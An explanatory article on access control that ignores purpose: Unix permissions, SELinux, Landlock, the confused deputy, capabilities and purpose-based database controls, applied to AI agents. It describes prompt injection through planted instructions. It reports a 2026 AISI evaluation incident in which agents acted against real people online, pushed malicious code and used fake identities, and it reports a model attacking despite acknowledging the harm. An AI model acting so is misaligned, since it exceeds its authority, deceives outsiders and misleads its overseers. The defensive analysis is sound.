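# Access control that checks which resource a process may use but not why it uses it

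## The same system calls can serve different purposes

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. On an ordinary computer, the operating system enforces most of these rules. It gives each process, or running program, an identity and a set of permissions. To use a file, device or network connection, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. For example, a process might ask the kernel to open a file or connect to a server. The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error.

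An access control decision usually depends on three things: the subject (the process making the request and the account it runs under), the object (the file, device or connection) and the operation (reading, writing, connecting). The component that makes the decision is a reference monitor if it checks every access, if no program can bypass or alter it, and if it is small enough for people to verify. The two classic families of access control, discretionary and mandatory, differ mainly in whether a file's owner or a system-wide policy sets the rules. Both use inputs of this kind, which don't include the reason for the request. Malicious software has exploited this for decades, since a program running under a user's account can generally open whatever the user can open.

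Not checking purpose matters more with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and running actions through tools. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request from the model to the harness, for instance to run a shell command. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents from inside the kernel, points out that one call can run arbitrary scripts, browse untrusted pages and touch many files. The kernel receives only the system calls that result. A Linux or Windows kernel works with processes, credentials, files, network sockets, memory pages and system calls, and has no native way to represent the fact that a process exists to answer a customer-support request, an example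 from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026).

In conventional software, the programmer decides in advance which system calls can follow which. The user gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses operations as it gathers information, so two routes to the same goal may open different files and contact different services. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that the text an agent works from mixes instructions with material it has read. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page, a code comment or other material for an instruction. Checks on system calls cannot detect prompt injection, because the calls that result from it are ordinary ones. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares such checks, as intuition only, to network filters that inspect packets but cannot detect a database command hidden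 in a web form.

Checks in the harness can use the text of the user's request, but they miss actions that happen below the harness. If an agent writes a script and runs it later, the harness handles only the request to run the script, not what the script does. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a code commit buried in such a script. The kernel handles all of the script's actions but has no record of the user's request. Much recent work tries to join the two levels, often with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel to observe or block events. The kernel first checks that each program will terminate and will not misuse memory. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF both to read the agent's encrypted traffic for signs of what it is trying to do and to record the system calls it then makes.

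### One agent, two tasks

Suppose a coding agent runs under a user's account, which may read the project folder and connect to the code host, the service where the project's code is published. The folder contains an inventory file and a test report. In task 1, the user asks the agent to publish the inventory on the code host. In task 2, the user asks it to publish only the test report. In both runs, the agent's process opens the inventory, reads it, connects to the code host and sends the contents.

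| System call | Object | Operation | Does it serve task 1 (publish the inventory)? | Does it serve task 2 (publish only the test report)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the inventory | Inventory file | Open for reading | Yes | Possibly, if the tests use it |
| Read it | Inventory file | Read | Yes | Possibly, if the tests use it |
| Connect | Code host | Connect | Yes | Yes, the report has to go there |
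| Send the contents | Connection to the code host | Write | Yes | No |

The subject is always the agent's process under the user's account. Task 2 could go wrong like this if, for example, the agent read a planted instruction in a file, ran an upload script that packs the whole folder, or misjudged which file the user meant. The system calls are the same in all three cases, and the same as when the user wanted the inventory published.

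The access decision can be written as a function D(subject, object, operation) that returns "allow" or "deny". At the moment of sending, both runs supply the same subject, object and operation, so D returns the same answer in both, but the user would want "allow" in task 1 and "deny" in task 2. Allowing the operation lets the agent disclose a file in task 2 that the user never agreed to disclose, while denying it prevents the agent from doing what the user asked in task 1.

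Better rules do not help if they use the same inputs. Giving D the complete history of the process's calls does not help in this example either, because the two histories are identical. Real runs would seldom match so exactly. An agent working on task 2 would normally also open the test report, and a monitor could use that as evidence of which task it was doing. But the monitor would still be guessing, because an agent could also open the test report during task 1.

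Permanently removing the permission would not solve the problem either, because the only row in the table that is clearly wrong for task 2 is essential to task 1. *AgenticOS* (2026) makes the more general point that calls such as open, read and connect are neutral individually, but a process allowed to combine them freely can do far more than its task requires.

To account for why a process uses a resource, a system has to change what it bases access decisions on. One way is to add an input, such as a stated purpose or a policy written for the task. Starting each task under its own account has the same effect, because the account then identifies the task.

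Another option is to restrict what the process may do after the access, so that it may read the inventory but may not then send anything over the network. *ContractWarden* (2026) describes such rules and notes that the usual Linux tools for confining programs, which set limits resource by resource, do not automatically express them. A rule like this protects the inventory in task 2 and still lets the tests read it, which is better than refusing the read. But it also blocks task 1, so somebody has to authorise an exception, and that exception is an input that varies with the task.

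The remaining option is to change what a process can request. *AgenticOS* proposes removing the agent's access to general system calls and issuing it single-use permissions for structured operations that match a declared task. If the agent can request "publish the test report" but cannot send arbitrary bytes, the two runs no longer produce the same request. The difficulty then lies in defining the operations and checking the declaration.

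Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents and found 1,127 rules about things observable at the system level. Only 26.4 per cent of the rules could be enforced as written. Another 64.2 per cent required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". A small but not negligible 9.4 per cent depended on the current request, like a rule against updating dependencies without approval. Most of the 1,127 rules concern good development practice, however, and the share that depends on the request could well be different among rules that protect confidential data.

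### Purpose and intent

The question "Why did the process read this file?" can be about purpose or intent. The purpose of an access is what the user, an organisation or a law authorised it for. Intent is what the acting program, person or agent is trying to achieve. A purpose can be written down before the run starts, but an observer has to infer intent.

In task 2, the agent's goal differs from the authorised purpose as soon as the agent falls for a planted instruction. The purpose is still to publish the test report, because the user has authorised nothing else, but the agent has mistaken a line in a file for an order and is now trying to publish the inventory. Zhou and Zhang explain this error by separating influence from authority. In their account, a document that an agent retrieves may supply facts for its decisions, but its presence in the agent's working text does not give it the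 power to approve a disclosure.

An agent can also upload the user's inventory to the code host by mistake. If it believes that the inventory is an appendix to the test report, its intent agrees with the purpose, so even a perfect detector of bad intent would allow the run. Conversely, an agent that wanted the inventory public for its own reasons would, in task 1, do exactly what the user had authorised.

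The purpose of a task also limits how an agent may carry it out. Zhou and Zhang use "grant" to mean a delegation of part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions. They treat the availability of a tool as showing only what the agent can invoke. Permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. An agent can therefore exceed its grant while completing its task.

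### The AI Security Institute's 2026 evaluation

Something of this kind happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute was comparing two simulated networks on which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

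In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that the agents could download tools for the challenge, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as distinct from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The label fits with respect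 to AISI's controls, which allowed the actions, but GitHub, the code host involved, confirmed that some of them violated its terms of service.

The purpose of the connection was to fetch tools. AISI concludes that the agents acted as they did to complete their assigned task. It had never instructed them to deceive anyone, and nobody had authorised the means they used. AISI adds important caveats. The events were few and the conditions unusual. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although similar behaviour also occurred when the instructions were sound. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI could not establish when, or whether, the agent understood that its targets were real.

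AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most evaluations around the start of October. The tighter network controls reduce what an agent can reach, but they do not distinguish a tool download from an attack over a connection that is still allowed.

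Asking an agent whether an action is harmful may not show whether it will take that action. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by AISI researchers, reports a test of this in simulation. The researchers added increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise to the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 continued its task. After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample observed, even after sixteen additions. Adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked under conditions in which they acknowledged the harm, although for some of them the gap between answers and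 actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often bad. For example, it took the presence of an instruction file for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, because the invalid justification makes the action look acceptable. It therefore matters a good deal who supplies any input added to repair D. A purpose the user recorded before the run is evidence of what the user authorised, while one the agent declares at the moment of access is only the agent's own account.

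## What discretionary and mandatory access control take into account

When a process opens a file on Linux, the kernel compares the process's identity with the file's markings.

### Discretionary access control

Under discretionary access control (DAC) on Unix systems, including Linux, a file's owner sets nine permission bits called the file's mode. Three bits apply to the owner, three to the file's group and three to everyone else. The three bits in each set control reading, writing and executing.

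Suppose the inventory from the earlier example belongs to a user called Maria and to the group "stock", with the mode `rw-r-----`. A process asks to open it for reading. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel proceeds as follows:

1. It walks along the file's path and checks at each directory that the process has permission to search it.
2. It compares the effective user ID of the process, the number of the account whose rights it is using, with the ID of the file's owner. If they match, it uses the owner's bits, here `rw-`.
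3. If they do not match, it looks for the file's group among the groups of the process. If it finds it, it uses the group's bits, here `r--`.
4. Otherwise it uses the bits for everyone else, here `---`.
5. In the set it has chosen, it looks up the bit for the requested operation and allows or refuses the request.

Maria's agent runs under her account, so the kernel checks the owner's permission bits and opens the file. A colleague in the file's group can read it but not change it. The administrator account, root, bypasses the check.

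An access-control list extends the same idea to users and groups that the owner names individually. Gruenbacher (2002), in *acl(5)*, gives this sample list:

| Entry | Permissions as written | Permissions in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | `rw-` | `rw-` |
| User lisa | `rw-` | `r--` |
| File's group | `r--` | `r--` |
| Group toolies | `rw-` | `r--` |
| Mask | `r--` | |
| Everyone else | `r--` | `r--` |

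The mask is an upper limit on all entries except those for the owner and for everyone else. If Lisa's text editor tries to write to the file, the kernel checks that she is not the owner, then finds the entry with her name. Her entry includes writing, but the mask does not, so the kernel denies the request without checking any groups she belongs to. A request to read would have succeeded. Every branch of the procedure compares either an identity or a permission bit, so Lisa's reason for editing the file cannot affect the decision.

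The kernel checks permission to read or write a file when a process opens it, but not at each later read or write (Salaün, 2026, in *Landlock*, the documentation of a Linux sandboxing facility). A process that opened the inventory to run some tests can therefore keep reading it after the tests have finished.

### Why a program gets all its user's rights

A process passes copies of its user and group IDs to the processes it starts, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. Maria's shell starts the harness, the harness starts a script that the agent wrote, and all three run as Maria, as would a game she installed.

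*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this kind of right ambient authority, because the process exercises it without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for approved visitors. A Unix program that calls `open()` supplies a file name and the kind of access it needs, but no credential. It cannot specify that it is using the access it received for running the tests, because it did not receive that access separately from the rest of Maria's rights.

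Finer identities would help, but access-control lists make them awkward to use. A list has to name its subjects, and someone has to keep the names up to date. Processes start and end constantly, so systems built on these lists use accounts instead, which usually only an administrator can create. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no implementation that treated individual processes as separate subjects. Each task could run under its own account, but accounts were not designed to be created and removed that often.

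The word "discretionary" refers to the owner's power to pass access on. Maria may change the mode or the list, and so may each of her processes, because they run with her ID. An agent could make the inventory readable to every account on the machine, and the kernel would treat this as Maria's decision. Her colleague in the group cannot change the mode, but he can copy the contents into his own file and share that, so DAC protects the inventory file much better than the information in it.

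### Mandatory access control

Mandatory access control (MAC) takes this discretion away: neither an owner nor an owner's programs can override the system-wide policy that administrators set.

The best-known model comes from military secrecy. Its first version appeared in Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). Each subject *s* has a clearance L(*s*) and each object *o* a classification L(*o*), both on one ordered scale, such as public < confidential < secret. The Bell-LaPadula model then has two rules:

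- No read up: *s* may read *o* only if L(*s*) ≥ L(*o*).
- No write down: *s* may write to *o* only if L(*s*) ≤ L(*o*).

The second rule stops even the most trusted people from writing to the least sensitive files, because a program might do the writing without its user's knowledge. Suppose a process *s* reads object *a* and writes to object *b*. The rules require L(*a*) ≤ L(*s*) ≤ L(*b*), so *b* is at least as highly classified as *a*. If another process reads *b* and writes to *c*, then L(*b*) ≤ L(*c*) for the same reason. The information therefore never reaches a lower level, however many steps the chain has.

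This result holds for all programs, including malicious ones, and no one has to inspect them. It does not cover covert channels, as Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*. These are indirect signals, such as variations in timing, that do not count as reads or writes in the model.

In the example, suppose the inventory is confidential and the code host is public. If the tests in task 2 use the inventory, the agent's process needs a confidential clearance, which prevents it from writing to the code host. This protects the inventory but makes tasks 1 and 2 impossible. The test report must be at least confidential because the process that wrote it had a confidential clearance, so nobody can publish it without an exception to the rules. The model doesn't take into account that the report contains only a count of passed and failed tests.

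### One rule in SELinux

Most mandatory policies on Linux today are used more to confine programs than to enforce levels of secrecy. SELinux, a security module in the Linux kernel, is a prominent example. According to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, it gives every process and resource a label with four fields: user, role, type and security level. Most rules use only the type. A process's type is also called its domain, and writing policy in terms of types is called type enforcement.

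A rule consists of its kind, a source type, a target type, a class of object and one or more permissions, in the syntax that documentation from CentOS sets out. Here is a simplified rule for the Apache web server:

`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file read;`

Apache runs in the domain `httpd_t`, and the website's files are labelled with the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. The class, `file`, limits the rule to ordinary files, not directories or network sockets, and the permission is `read`. A working policy grants several related permissions together, such as opening the file and reading its attributes. A rule can also cover a group of domains. An example in Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* lets every user domain execute the files with a certain label.

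When a visitor requests a web page, Apache requests the file from the kernel. The kernel checks the DAC rules first and uses SELinux only if they allow the request. SELinux then looks for a rule that matches the domain, type, class and permission. It finds the one above, allows the read and caches the result for the next request. If Apache instead requests the database's files, which have the type `mysqld_db_t`, no rule matches and SELinux refuses by default.

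Mandatory access control is more precise than DAC because it can give two programs under the same account different rights. But the decision still has the form D(subject, object, operation). *The SELinux Notebook* lists the inputs as the source and target labels, the object class and the permissions.

### How a fixed job can stand in for a purpose

For many programs this is enough, because the domain already implies what the access is for. For example, SELinux lets processes in the domain `passwd_t` update the file in which Linux keeps its users' scrambled passwords, and a user's shell can enter that domain only by running the `passwd` program. Users can therefore alter the file for practically no purpose except changing a password. The policy has no field for that purpose, but a programmer built it into `passwd`.

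Roles do something similar for people. In SELinux, an administrator can assign an ordinary account to a class of user that cannot run `sudo` or `su`, the commands for acting as another user, including root. But a role describes a person's job, which is broader than a purpose. A payroll clerk has the same role when preparing payslips as when looking up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity.

Linux also lets a process restrict itself with seccomp, by installing a filter that receives the number of each system call and the values of its arguments. The filter can forbid whole categories of calls, such as those that create network connections. For a file name, however, the argument is only the address in memory where the name is stored. The filter cannot read the name at that address, so it could not tell the inventory from the test report. This restriction is deliberate, because a program could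 otherwise change the name between the check and the use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other tools.

Landlock is one such tool. Its rules specify what a process may do beneath a given directory or with a given network port. A profile for a coding agent might allow reading the project folder, writing to a temporary folder and connecting to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Child processes inherit the restrictions, so they still apply to a script that the agent writes and later runs, while the checks in a harness do not. The network rules identify ports, not hosts, so permission to use port 443 covers nearly every site on the web as well as the code host. Limiting the agent to the code host also requires a firewall or proxy.

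If a program only converts images, a profile that lets it read one folder and write to another comes close to a description of its purpose. An agent has no such job. In the morning it may need to download a new version of a software library, at noon to publish the inventory, and in the afternoon to summarise a confidential document that should go nowhere. Let P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ be the sets of permissions that its tasks need. A fixed profile has to contain all of them:

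P = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

While the agent works on task *i*, it also holds every permission in P that is not in Pᵢ. The more varied its tasks are, the more of these extra permissions it holds, and the less we can tell from the profile what it should be doing now.

Under Landlock, a process can add restrictions to itself but never remove any, so the harness cannot freely adjust its profile from one task to the next. The harness could start a new process with a narrower profile for each task. Someone or something would then have to work out the right profile from the user's request, and task policies take this approach.

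### The confused deputy

A program with a fixed job can also go wrong when it works for two parties at once. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic case, "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The events took place about eleven years before publication.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT. Users had no right to write in SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

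That directory also contained (SYSX)BILL, the billing information. One user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file for writing because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

None of the obvious fixes to the compiler works. Refusing to write debugging output outside the user's own directory would block users who had good reasons to send it elsewhere. Refusing any name that begins with SYSX would block users with legitimate access to that directory, and the name did not yet exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would require somebody to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. According to Hardy, the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when Tymshare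 added the licence for an unrelated reason.

The compiler acted for both the user, who authorized it to write the debugging output, and Tymshare, which authorized it to write the statistics. It "had no way of expressing these intents", in Hardy's words, so the operating system allowed anything that either authority permitted. Miller and colleagues, who tell a slightly simplified version, stress that the compiler was entitled to its access but used it "for the wrong purpose".

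Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. In the notation of the earlier example, the decision became D(subject, object, operation, authority). A request to open (SYSX)BILL with the user's authority would now correctly fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had been growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked.

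Linux still has programs that run with the rights of their owner instead of those of the user who starts them. Salaün warns that such a program may become a confused deputy if a sandboxed process starts it under restrictions it was not designed for. Landlock therefore requires ordinary processes to give up the ability to gain rights in this way before they sandbox themselves.

### What capabilities repair and what they leave open

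Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and grants the right to use it. (Linux also uses the word for something different, portions of root's power such as the power to change the owner of any file.) In this design, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file from the start. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to give, so they can't make the compiler write there by typing the file's name.

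Miller and colleagues distinguish two improvements. First, the process now has to select an authority each time, so it can keep track of what each one is for. Second, because an object's name and the right to use it are passed together, nobody can name an object and have someone else's authority applied to it. Selection alone would not be enough, because a program that tries each of its authorities until one works is open to the same confusion as before.

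In ordinary Unix, a file descriptor is close to a capability. A process receives one when it opens a file and can pass it to another process. In task 2, the harness could open the test report and pass the descriptor to a small upload program that has no right to open files. That program could send the report but not the inventory, regardless of any planted instructions the agent read.

An old objection to capabilities was that they spread too easily for a mandatory policy to control. In 1984, the security researcher Earl Boebert described an attack on the rule against writing down to a lower level. A low-level process stores its capability to write to a low-level file in that same file. A high-level process, which may read low-level files, reads the capability and uses it to write secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues accept that this works if capabilities can go wherever data can.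 But nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the high-level process can read the file's data without obtaining any capabilities from it, and the rule holds.

Capabilities do not restrict the purpose for which a process uses an object it is allowed to use. Miller and colleagues write that the confusion in their compiler example cannot occur "as long as the compiler uses each key for its intended purpose". Only the compiler's own code records what each key is for, and the operating system does not check that record. This may be acceptable for a compiler, because a programmer has fixed the use of each key in advance and others can review the code.

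An agent decides in each run how to use its capabilities, partly based on text that strangers may have written. Suppose that in task 2 it has one capability to read the inventory for the tests and another to write to the code host for the report. A planted instruction to upload the inventory doesn't need to supply a capability, because the agent already holds both and can combine them. If the agent follows the instruction, it uses its own authority on objects it is allowed to use, and only its reason for using them is wrong.

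### The case for checks that ignore purpose

There are good reasons to leave purpose out of the decision. These checks are fast because they compare a few numbers or labels, and SELinux caches the results. The same request under the same policy gets the same answer, so an administrator can reproduce a refusal and find the rule responsible. Administrators can also test a policy before enforcing it by using SELinux's permissive mode, which logs the requests the policy would refuse without blocking them. A language model that judged the purpose of each access would be much slower and might give different answers to the same request.

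These checks can also be analyzed. The short proof for the Bell-LaPadula rules applies even to programs that nobody has written yet. Tymshare's fourteen operators suggest, however, that only simple policies have this advantage, because a rule can ignore purpose and still be too complicated for anyone to foresee its effects.

The strongest argument for these checks is that they limit damage whatever the motive. Red Hat notes that if an attacker takes over Apache, SELinux still confines the attacker to the server's normal functions and the files the policy allows, which by default exclude users' home directories. This protection works even if nobody recognises the attack. Salaün likewise says Landlock aims to limit harm from both bugs and malicious behaviour. This is very useful for agents, because many different errors can lead to the same upload. An agent also cannot get past such a check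 by giving a bad justification like those Mythos 5 gave in AISI's simulations.

Defenders can add that narrower permissions shrink the remaining gap. The principle of least privilege requires that every program run with only the permissions its task needs. According to Miller and colleagues, this requires subjects as small as a single running program and objects as small as a single file. If every process were limited in this way, there would seem to be little left to misuse.

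In the two-task example, least privilege would keep the agent away from Maria's email and stored passwords in both tasks. For the inventory, the result depends on whether the tests use it. If they don't, the agent can do task 2 without permission to read the inventory. The wrongful upload then cannot happen, provided that someone has set separate permissions for the two tasks.

If the tests do use the inventory, least privilege fails to separate the tasks:

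| Permission | Task 1 (publish the inventory) | Task 2 (publish only the test report) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inventory | Needed | Needed for the tests |
| Write and read the test report | Not needed | Needed |
| Send data to the code host | Needed | Needed |

Task 2 needs every permission that task 1 needs. An agent that does all of task 2 in one process can therefore publish the inventory, even if it has only the permissions that task 2 needs.

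Splitting the work between two processes prevents either one from uploading the inventory file directly. One process runs the tests and may read the inventory but not use the network. The other may read the test report and send it to the code host but has no access to the inventory. Whoever sets these permissions has to know that Maria wants only the report published, so her purpose shapes the permissions even though the kernel never receives it.

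The report still connects the two processes. A failing test might print the inventory records it was comparing, as tests often do to help programmers find the fault. The second process would then publish those records with the report, and the kernel would have no basis for blocking it.

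## Adding a stated purpose to the access decision

Under data protection law, whether an access is lawful depends on its purpose, which D(subject, object, operation) does not take as an input. For example, Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". A bookshop that asked for a customer's address to deliver a book cannot simply reuse it for advertising, even if the same employee handles both deliveries and advertising under one account.

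According to *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems under GDPR* (2019), programmers usually associate a purpose with a program and treat data as a resource that any program can use. The GDPR instead ties the purpose to the data. If a shop collects an address for one reason, any program's later use of that address has to be consistent with that reason.

Van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* that an organisation has to judge case by case whether a new purpose is incompatible with the original one. It must consider how the two purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards apply. A computer therefore cannot decide compatibility just by checking whether two purposes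 have the same name. Some archival, historical, statistical and scientific uses count as compatible.

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use a patient's medical record for treatment, payment and its own health care operations without the patient's written authorisation. The hospital needs that authorisation for most marketing, and for research it generally needs the authorisation or a waiver from a review board. A doctor who opens a file to treat the patient and later opens it for a study makes the same request to the computer both times but needs a different legal ground each time.

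### Hippocratic databases

In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) at IBM proposed a database that would take purpose into account. They named it after the oath in which doctors promise to keep patients' information confidential. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, describe it as the first approach they knew of for building privacy protection into relational databases.

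Agrawal and colleagues sketch the design and illustrate it with an imaginary online bookshop. Each customer's record includes the purposes the customer has agreed to. Alice agrees only to "purchase", while Bob also agrees to "registration" and "recommendations". The shop's privacy officer sets up two more tables. For each combination of purpose and field, one table lists the outside companies that may receive the data and how long the shop may keep it, and the other lists the employees and applications that may use the field for that purpose.

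Every query has to state a purpose, and the database then checks it at three points:

1. Before running the query, the database checks that the user may act for the stated purpose and may use every requested field for it.
2. While running the query, it leaves out the records of customers who did not agree to the purpose. A query for "recommendations" finds Bob's books but not Alice's.
3. Before returning the results, it compares the query with that user's usual queries for that purpose.

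The third check is needed because users can lie about their purpose. Mallory, a dishonest customer service employee, first requests credit card numbers for the purpose "purchase". The database rejects the query because only the application that charges the cards may use that field. Mallory then requests the email addresses of all registered customers, again for "purchase". This query passes the first two checks because customer service needs email addresses to answer questions about orders.

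The third check might catch a request for every address, because customer service normally looks up only customers with unfinished orders, and fewer than 1,000 records a day. But the database would be detecting the unusual quantity of data, not the false purpose. If Mallory copied a few dozen addresses a day from unfinished orders, the queries would look like ordinary work.

The recorded purposes also determine when the shop deletes data. It deletes Alice's order after a month but keeps Bob's for ten years because he agreed to recommendations. Deletion does not depend on whether people who query the database state their purpose honestly.

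### The purpose tree and the compliance test

In IBM's main design, one set of purposes covers a customer's whole record. Suppose Bob gives his business phone number only so the shop can contact him, but accepts telemarketing calls at home. A telemarketing query could then also return his business number. The shop could define separate purposes for telemarketing at home and at work to prevent this, but the list of purposes would soon become long.

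Byun and colleagues developed a more precise model, which they call purpose-based access control. It attaches purposes to data at any level, from a whole category down to a single item, and arranges the purposes in a tree. This is part of their example, with some names written out:

- General purpose
  - Administration
    - Profiling
    - Analysis
  - Purchase
  - Shipping
  - Marketing
    - Direct marketing
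      - Email
        - Special offers
        - Service updates
      - Phone
    - Third-party marketing

Each data item has a set of allowed intended purposes (AIP) and a set of prohibited intended purposes (PIP). Each request has an access purpose (AP), which is one node of the tree. The system grants the request only if both of these conditions hold:

AP ∈ AIP↓ and AP ∉ PIP↕

AIP↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. PIP↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. A prohibition therefore always overrides a permission.

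Take a customer's contact details with AIP = {Administration, Direct marketing} and PIP = {Email}. Four requests turn out as follows:

| Access purpose | In AIP↓? | In PIP↕? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Yes, below Direct marketing | No | Grant |
| Service updates | Yes, below Direct marketing | Yes, below Email | Refuse |
| Direct marketing | Yes | Yes, above Email | Refuse |
| Shipping | No | No | Refuse |

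The system denies the request in the third row, even though the customer allowed direct marketing, because direct marketing includes email and granting the request could lead to the use the customer ruled out. The requester has to name a narrower purpose, such as Phone. Prohibiting the general purpose at the top of the tree blocks every request, because every other purpose lies below it.

In a later version for relational databases, users state the purpose in the query itself. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, extend the query language SQL with a clause for this:

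`SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`

The sample table has three customers. John has prohibited the use of his name for marketing, so a marketing query may return only Paul's and Jack's names. If the marketing department asks for incomes instead, the query may return only Paul's. Jack's income is excluded because he has prohibited its use for third-party marketing, which falls under "marketing" in the tree.

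The 2005 model also lets an organisation set some rules for everyone. A label on a category of data applies to every item in it, and labels on individual items cannot override a "strong" label. A company could use a strong prohibition to keep all children's data out of marketing, even if the label on an individual record allows that use.

The decision now has the form D(subject, object, operation, purpose), and it is still as predictable as ordinary access control. It can also be fast: for a list of fewer than 32 purposes, Agrawal and colleagues suggest storing one bit per purpose, so that a single operation on two numbers can check whether a record allows the stated purpose. However, the compliance test cannot check whether the access purpose it receives is true, so a false purpose can lead to a wrong decision.

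### Declared purposes and roles

The simplest way to learn the purpose of a request is to ask the person making it. Byun and Li acknowledge that a system that relies only on this answer depends completely on its users' honesty. Nothing in the database stops a user from stating a false purpose. The declaration still has some value because it leaves a record that an auditor can later compare with what the person did. It also makes an honest employee think about the reason for the request.

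Byun and Li therefore add a check on the person's role. An administrator authorises each role for certain purposes, and the system rejects any other purpose before it looks at the data. Conditions can restrict the authorisation further. In one example, employees in email marketing may state the purpose "service updates" only if their personnel entry assigns them to that work, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. A shipping clerk could not state this purpose.

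Roles limit which purposes a person can state, but the person can still state a false one from those the role allows. Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2009), in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, give the example of a physician who reads a patient's file once for treatment and another time for research. The hospital has good reasons to authorise the same role for both purposes. If the physician opens the file for research but states "treatment", the request still passes the role check.

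The system could also take the purpose from the application. Byun and Li consider registering each application with one purpose, which works if the application can do only one narrow job but fails if it is complex and uses data for several purposes. A general-purpose agent is an extreme case of such a complex application. They also consider inferring the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department opens a customer's address in the shipping application during working hours, the purpose is probably shipping. They expect it to be hard to infer the purpose both accurately and efficiently.

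### Purposes that follow from a workflow

A workflow is a set of tasks people carry out in a particular order to reach a goal. Jafari and colleagues propose determining the purpose of an access from its workflow, so employees no longer have to state it separately. For example, a blood test can belong to a patient's treatment or to a research project, and the surrounding steps show which.

In one prototype, a policy officer assigns a purpose to each workflow. When an employee tries to start a workflow, the system lists every access it could involve, attaches the purpose to each and checks them all against the policy. If any access would violate the policy, the workflow does not start. This can be too strict, because the workflow might not have needed the forbidden access. The system could instead check each task as it begins, but a refusal could then leave the work half done, with data already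 read for a purpose that will not be achieved.

*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) presents a monitor that checks each step and also looks ahead. Its example is a company that finds jobs for students. An employee interviews a student, who then decides whether the company may see their academic transcripts. The company collects the permitted information, searches for jobs and proposes some of them to the student. To keep the process unbiased, the employee who does the interview must not do the search, but the same employee must present the proposals.

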